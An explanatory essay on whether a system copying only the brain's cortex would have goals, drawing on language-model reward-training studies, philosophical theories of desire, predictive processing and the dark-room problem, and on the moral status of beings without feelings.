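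With one attempt per problem, the models trained with reward did better. With many attempts, the base models caught up and then solved more problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models could already produce good lines of reasoning, and that reward had mostly made the models choose them more often. They also checked some of the reasoning by hand, because a model can reach a correct number by luck. But a base model that cannot pick the correct attempt out of hundreds has not really solved the problem.

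Karan and Du addressed that difficulty in *Reasoning with Sampling*, published in October 2025. Their method uses no further training, no reward and no outside check on the answers. The base model writes part of a solution, then goes back to a random point and rewrites everything after it. The method tends to keep the new version if the model itself considers it more probable. Repeating this favours solutions that are probable as a whole, whereas ordinary writing chooses one word at a time and can wander into a dead end. These are the approximate results for one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

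| Method | Maths problems solved | Programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, writing normally | 50% | 33% |
| Base model with Karan and Du's method | 75% | 57% |
| Model trained with reward on maths | 79% | 54% |

This is the strongest evidence against Byrnes's argument. The model's own predictions were enough to identify better reasoning, and they worked almost as well as reward in maths and slightly better in programming. The evidence is not entirely clean, because Karan and Du, rather than the model, came up with the procedure for going back and rewriting. The makers of Qwen2.5-Math had also trained it partly on text written by an earlier model, which they had trained with reward, so some of the benefits of reward may have reached the base model through that text.

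Other results suggest that reward can teach something new. In May 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model with reward for much longer than usual, on a wide variety of problems. It learned to solve some puzzles that the starting model had failed on every attempt. In September, Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model a set of made-up operations on strings of letters, then rewarded it for correctly applying two in a row. It could then apply longer sequences than it had practised. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the same problems did not have this effect.

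In December 2025 Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue offered a way to reconcile these findings. They trained small models from scratch on artificial problems, so they knew exactly what was in each model's training data. Training with rewards extended what a model could do when it already had the basic skills and the problems were slightly too hard for it. It added little when the first stage of training had covered the problems well, or when the problems were far too difficult.

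Byrnes's claim therefore seems too strong for language models. They can learn many ways of working through a problem from prediction. Reward makes them use the good ones more reliably, and in the right conditions it helps them combine skills in new ways.

### How far the comparison with the cortex goes

A base model copies these ways of thinking from text written by people who had a hypothalamus and a brainstem, and reward had presumably helped those people learn how to think. This leaves a large gap in any argument from language models to a cortex that never had subcortical structures. A child also learns from other people but has to pay attention to them first, and Byrnes thinks innate drives help with that, as do Leopold and Averbeck. A language model does not need such a drive, because engineers choose what it reads.

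The comparison works better for a cortex that has already learned a great deal. A base model can describe hunger, argue for a cause or continue a story about someone who wants revenge, but there is no evidence that it wants any of these things itself. Its detailed knowledge of goals is close to what Hawkins means by a map, although the model is less inert than a paper map because it can imitate someone with goals.

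Training with reward makes models harder to compare with Hawkins's picture. He imagines a source of motives separate from the map, as the old brain is separate from the cortex. Developers instead use reward to change the same network that learned to predict, and the model then works without further reward. Any tendencies it has acquired are part of the map. Animals differ in this respect, since a mouse that suddenly loses its dopamine still knows where the food is but stops going to get it.

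Byrnes does not expect language models to reach general intelligence, according to Asterisk. He thinks developers will eventually turn to machines that learn continuously, plan with a world model and have a steering part. Language models now solve very hard problems in mathematics and programming. But the most capable ones have had both kinds of training, so their success does not show what prediction alone could have achieved.

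A better test of his argument would be a machine that learned without human-written text, chose for itself what to examine and had no reward. Monty comes closer to this than a language model, but none of its published tests requires a long chain of thought.

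## What it would mean for a cortex-only system to have no goals

Monty chooses "goal-states" for its sensor, yet Hawkins expects a machine that copies only the cortex to have no goals of its own. Both can be right, because people use the word "goal" for at least three things:

- a target that a system represents, such as the destination in a route planner
- a disposition to bring something about, such as a thermostat's tendency to keep a room at 20 °C
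- something that a system cares about, so that getting it or missing it matters to the system itself

A route planner can hold an exact address and the best way there without doing anything to get there. An old-fashioned thermostat reliably warms a room because a metal strip bends as the room cools and switches on the heater, but it has no model of the room, and there is no reason to think the cold bothers it. A hungry mouse remembers where it found food, goes to get it and presumably feels bad until it eats.

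The mouse has all three kinds of goal at once, but an animal can also have some kinds without the others. Mice without dopamine seem to know where food is and to like it, but hardly try to get it.

A cortex that can plan a route or a chess move has to represent where the plan leads, so a working cortex-only system would almost certainly have goals in the sense that a route planner has them. It is much less clear whether the system would be disposed to carry out its plans, or would care how they turned out. Philosophers disagree about which of these a desire requires.

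### Desire as a disposition to act

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that a desire is a disposition to act. In the simplest version, a creature desires something if it is disposed to act in ways that bring it about. This would mean that people who tend to stutter want to stutter, so many philosophers prefer a version in which a creature desires something if it is disposed to do whatever it believes is likely to bring it about. A woman who wants a mango will go to the fridge, the shop or a friend, depending on where she thinks she can get one.

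A thermostat wants nothing on this version, because it has no beliefs. A cortex-only system could have many beliefs but might not be disposed to act on them. The businessman with auto-activation deficit shows how hard this can be to judge. He played bridge well once someone suggested it, so perhaps he was disposed to play the whole time he lay on his bed. But if that counts as wanting to play, then people want to do almost anything they would do on request.

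The philosopher Galen Strawson challenged the action theory of desire in 1994 with an imaginary species called the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures who are rooted to the ground and care deeply about the local weather. A Weather Watcher might long for sunshine and feel disappointed when it rains, but it can't do anything about the weather and has no disposition to try. If such creatures are possible, desire doesn't require a disposition to act. According to the blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018), the philosophers Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker, who defend the action theory, seem to have found this counterexample particularly troublesome.

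A defender of the dispositional theory could reply that a Weather Watcher would bring out the sun if it could, and so has a disposition that is never triggered. Milligan, in *Whimsical Desires*, argues against stretching the idea this far. If any condition at all can trigger a disposition, then everyone with a desire automatically has one, because they would act if they could. That protects the theory from counterexamples but makes it almost trivial.

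Strawson held that to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have happened and displeasure when it seems not to have. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, agrees that the Weather Watchers defeat the action theory, but thinks Strawson does little to support this link between desire and pleasure.

A cortex-only system might control a body but have no source of feeling, whereas the Weather Watchers have feelings but cannot act. It is closer to the Aldebaranians, whom Strawson also imagined. They have beliefs, sensations and thoughts but no pleasure, displeasure or emotion, and on his theory they want nothing. A cortex on its own would also have no desires in Strawson's sense if pleasure arises beneath the cortex, as Panksepp and Solms think, but it might have some if the orbitofrontal cortex can produce pleasure by itself.

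### Desire as reward

Two other philosophers, Carolyn Morillo and Timothy Schroeder, base their theories on neuroscience. Both think that a single brain system, which releases dopamine in response to reward, is responsible for the usual signs of desire, such as effort and enjoyment. Morillo argues that activity in this system is pleasure, and that episodes of pleasure are desires. Schroeder argues that the activity causes pleasure but is not itself pleasure. He thinks its essential role is a kind of unconscious learning, which makes whatever led to a reward more likely to happen again.

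For Schroeder, to desire something is to represent it as a reward, in the sense that the representation drives this learning. Suppose a football fan sees her team win. Her cortex recognises the result, which makes her dopamine neurons release more dopamine. Her desire for the team to win is that connection. Cheering and pleasure are normal effects of the desire, but she could have it without them.

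On this theory, a desire needs both a representation, which the cortex can supply, and a reward system, which lies mostly below the cortex. Disconnecting the cortex from that system would therefore end all its desires at once, even if it could still describe everything it used to want. Of the main theories, this one fits Hawkins's view best.

But the mice that cannot make dopamine are a problem for Schroeder's theory. If their preference for sweet water is a desire, then either desire doesn't require the dopamine system or some reward-based learning can happen without it. Critics also find it strange that, under his theory, a creature could want sunny days without enjoying them or being moved to do anything about them. His supporters can answer that researchers have to discover what desire is, as chemists did with water, and that the answer may not match our ordinary idea of it.

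Other philosophers think that to desire something is to believe that it is good, or for it to appear good. A cortex that had learned such judgements could perhaps keep them without the subcortical structures. The professor with athymhormia, who did things only because he thought he ought to, fits this theory better than Strawson's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the difficulty that rats seem to want to get away from cats although they probably have no idea of goodness.

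### Goals as predictions

All of these theories except the last distinguish wanting something from believing something. Philosophers often explain the difference by saying that a person should change a belief that doesn't match the world, whereas an unsatisfied desire gives the person a reason to change the world. On the view associated with David Hume, beliefs alone never move anyone to act.

Supporters of predictive processing, a family of theories that includes the free energy principle, often argue that the brain doesn't need desires separate from its predictions. The philosopher Andy Clark proposes that desires are predictions that the brain acts to make true instead of revising. For example, a person who wants coffee predicts its taste, and this prediction is wrong until they make and drink some. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum explain in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* that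 a desire's strength depends on how much weight the brain gives the prediction compared with what it senses.

If Clark is right, a cortex that does nothing but predict might already have goals. In 1992 the mathematician David Mumford suggested that the cortex strives for perfect prediction, a state he compared to nirvana, in which "nothing surprises you". Klein (2018) quotes this remark in *What do predictive coders want?* while discussing why perfect prediction would be a strange goal for an animal.

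But a prediction can cause its own fulfillment without being a goal. The philosopher Dennis Stampe imagined a tennis player who believes that serving in a particular way will make him double-fault. The belief makes him nervous, and he serves in exactly that way. Stampe used the example against the theory that desires are dispositions to act, but it is also a problem for Clark's proposal, because the player's expectation led to the action that fulfilled it even though he didn't want to double-fault.

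### The dark-room problem

The dark-room problem is the question of why animals explore and play if brains exist to avoid surprise. A dark, silent room is about as predictable as a place can be, so a creature that only wanted to predict its input should find one and stay there.

In 2012 Friston, Thornton and Clark discussed it in the form of a conversation between a physicist (Karl Friston), an information theorist (Chris Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Friston replied that surprise depends on what a creature expects as well as on what it senses. He distinguished two quantities:

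- *H*(*s*), which measures how variable the input *s* is
- *H*(*s* | *m*), the average surprise of that input for a creature with the model *m*

A dark room keeps *H*(*s*) very low, but according to Friston, creatures minimise *H*(*s* | *m*). As an invented example, suppose that a creature's model gives light a probability of 0.9 and darkness a probability of 0.1. Light then has a surprise of about 0.15 bits, and darkness about 3.3 bits. If it is light outdoors 90 per cent of the time, the creature's average surprise there is

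0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.3 ≈ 0.47 bits.

In a dark room, a creature that does not expect darkness has a surprise of 3.3 bits at every moment, even though nothing changes, so it should leave. An animal that evolved in caves expects darkness and should stay, as many cave animals do.

The reply works only if the creature keeps expecting light, so some of its expectations must resist learning. Otherwise, a long stay in the room might raise the probability it gives to darkness to 0.99. The surprise of darkness would then be about 0.01 bits, and the creature would have no reason to leave.

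According to *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, these expectations can be learned or innate, and the innate ones include an aversion to dehydration and low blood sugar. Friston's reply is therefore much less useful for a cortex-only system, because the expectations that would drive a hungry animal out of a dark room depend heavily on the hypothalamus, which such a system lacks.

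Thornton objected more broadly that a creature can reduce surprise in almost any way, depending on how it assigns probabilities. He imagined four robots that film football matches and try to minimise surprise. A pink elephant walks onto the pitch, and each robot sees a pink blob. One robot crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view of the blob's edge. Another expects images to consist of blobs and does nothing. The third expects to see fine textures, so it wanders off and ends up in front of a tartan flag. The fourth robot, which understands football, runs away.

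Friston answered that evolution, or a designer, would select the robot with the most suitable expectations. Clark agreed that selection limits the possibilities, but doubted that the free energy principle could explain every important feature of the human mind. If Thornton is right, we could infer very little about what a cortex would do from knowing that it avoids surprise. We would also need to know what expectations its wiring contains, and where they came from.

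### Klein's objection

The philosopher Colin Klein thinks the dark room is only the most vivid example of a larger problem. In *Predictive Processing*, Klein (2020) argues that the theory has "no desires, no drives, no reward signals", which makes it hard to explain motivation in a biologically plausible way. A system that learns only that its last guess was wrong may need many more guesses, like a parent who offers a toddler one food after another and hears only "no". One of his worries is that this would be too slow for an animal with a lion approaching.

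Junker and colleagues describe another of Klein's arguments, about how values change. Suppose a person drinks because of the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water". This prediction has to persist despite contrary evidence, or a person who went thirsty for a long time would learn to stop expecting water. But if the person finds out that the water is contaminated, the prediction should change at once. An exception for contaminated water would solve this case, but the brain would need a practically endless list of exceptions to cover every other case. A person whose desires are separate from their beliefs can keep the same beliefs about where the water is and stop wanting it.

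The devaluation test supports Klein's distinction, since monkeys without an amygdala can learn where food is but struggle to adjust when a meal changes the food's value. A supporter of predictive processing could say that fullness changes what the monkey predicts about its own body, but the cortex would still have to get information about the body from elsewhere.

### Preferences under another name

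Junker and colleagues argue that some newer versions of predictive processing avoid Klein's objection because they contain desires after all. In models that Friston and others introduced in 2015, an agent compares possible courses of action by calculating

expected free energy = expected ambiguity + risk.

An action has lower ambiguity if it is likely to reduce the agent's uncertainty, and lower risk if it is likely to lead to an outcome the agent prefers. The agent tends to choose the action with the lowest sum of ambiguity and risk.

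These models store preferred outcomes separately from beliefs about the world. Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers seeing red to seeing blue but sees only blue. It learns that its surroundings are blue but still prefers red. They conclude that the agent has both beliefs and desires, even if modelers call its preferences "prior beliefs".

A cortex-only system might have no preferences. According to Junker and colleagues, an agent with no preferred outcomes chooses whatever reduces its uncertainty most, so it would leave a dark room and explore. According to the review *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, active inference without preferences leads an agent only towards a more accurate picture of its surroundings. The simplest version of predictive processing, however, implies that the agent should stay in the dark room, so the theory doesn't give a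 single answer about what a cortex without drives would do.

Even if exploring counts as a goal, it comes from the formula, and nobody has shown that the cortex uses this formula. The DishBrain experiments don't settle whether it does, because their results have a simpler explanation.

### A cortex that has lost its drives

A person who lost all subcortical drives in middle age would still have a cortex full of plans, preferences and opinions. Many of these plans would be instrumental, meaning they served some other purpose. Someone who buys food because they are hungry has no reason to buy it once hunger has disappeared for good. But people also come to want some things for their own sake, such as a team's success or a friend's welfare.

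In 1937 the American psychologist Gordon Allport argued that adult motives often become independent of the needs they grew out of. One of his examples was a former sailor who still longs for the sea, although he no longer needs it to earn a living. If Allport is right, losing a drive need not remove every goal it helped create. However, the sailor still has a hypothalamus and a reward system, which may sustain the longing.

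Monkeys without an amygdala still have some value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex, which suggests that the cortex can keep registering value after losing a major source of information about it. But those monkeys still had hunger, which kept their values up to date. A cortex with no drives might keep treating peanuts as valuable long after they had stopped meeting any need.

A 1978 experiment suggests that learned behaviour can outlast the signals that support it, but not for long. Roy Wise and colleagues trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, then gave them pimozide, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors. The rats pressed almost normally at first, then less with each session, much like undrugged rats whose lever had stopped delivering food. Wise thought the drug had taken the pleasure out of eating, while other researchers argued that it made the rats less willing or able to work.

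Habits might outlast deliberate goals, because an animal acting from habit doesn't check whether the result is still worth having. But many habits of movement depend on the striatum as well as the cortex, so a cortex-only system could lose them too. It might keep habits of thought, such as adding up any row of numbers it saw, although the professor's empty mind suggests that these also depend on the basal ganglia.

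A cortex-only system would most likely still know what it used to want, and might still judge some of those things to be good, but it would act on them less and less. No one knows how long this decline would take. The professor kept his sense of duty for seven years, but he had lost only part of one system.

### A cortex that never had any drives

A cortex that had never had subcortical drives would have no old values to fall back on. The main theories of desire differ about what each kind of cortex could want:

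| What a desire is | A cortex that lost its drives | A cortex that never had any |
|---|---|---|
| A disposition to act on beliefs | Some desires, if it can still start actions | None, unless its wiring makes it explore or avoid surprise |
| A disposition to feel pleasure | None if pleasure needs deeper structures | The same |
| A judgement that something is good | Whatever judgements it still remembers | None, unless it can learn what "good" means without ever having felt anything good |
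| Something represented as a reward | None, because nothing drives reward-based learning | None |
| A prediction that action makes true | Old expectations, until experience changes them | Only those built into its wiring |

The table assumes that the cortex is awake and has learned something, which may not be true of one that never had any drives. If Leopold and Averbeck are right that the hypothalamus trains the young cortex, such a cortex might never learn enough to form a plan. Lack of knowledge, rather than indifference, would then explain why it had no goals.

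Engineers could supply the knowledge instead, which is the case Hawkins has in mind. His conclusion is most secure if the machine only makes predictions. If it can also act, its designers have to give it a rule for choosing between actions, and that rule may amount to a goal in the sense that a thermostat has one.

### Whether such a system would matter morally

Some philosophers think that a being without pleasure or pain has no interests, so nothing can be good or bad for it. Chalmers disagrees in *Sentience and Moral Status*, using the example of "philosophical Vulcans", conscious beings who perceive, think and act but, unlike the Vulcans of *Star Trek*, never feel any pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. He thinks killing one to save an hour's drive would be monstrous.

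In his lectures on metaphysics, Immanuel Kant said that rational beings without pleasure or displeasure would "cognize all objects without being moved by them", however much they knew. If so, Chalmers's Vulcans, who also lack these feelings, couldn't want anything. Chalmers replies that a Vulcan could judge science important and work to advance it for that reason. He also points to evidence that the brain has different systems for wanting and liking.

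Animals can want something without liking it, but this evidence is less helpful for understanding a cortex-only system, because the system for wanting relies on dopamine from the midbrain. A cortex without that system might neither want nor like anything.

The philosopher Luke Roelofs replied to Chalmers that consciousness matters morally when it motivates, whether through feelings or through judgements that something is worth doing. On this view, Vulcans count morally, but a conscious being that nothing could motivate would not. A cortex-only system with no goals would be such a being, if it were conscious at all.

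Chalmers thinks this still leaves out too much. He imagines "pure thinkers", who have rich conscious thoughts about mathematics or philosophy but no senses, feelings or motivation to act. He thinks killing one would be very seriously wrong. But he accepts that a pure thinker may want to think, and that it isn't clear whether a being could think without wanting to. If thinking requires that desire, a conscious cortex that could think would have at least one goal, and it would matter morally on Roelofs's view too.
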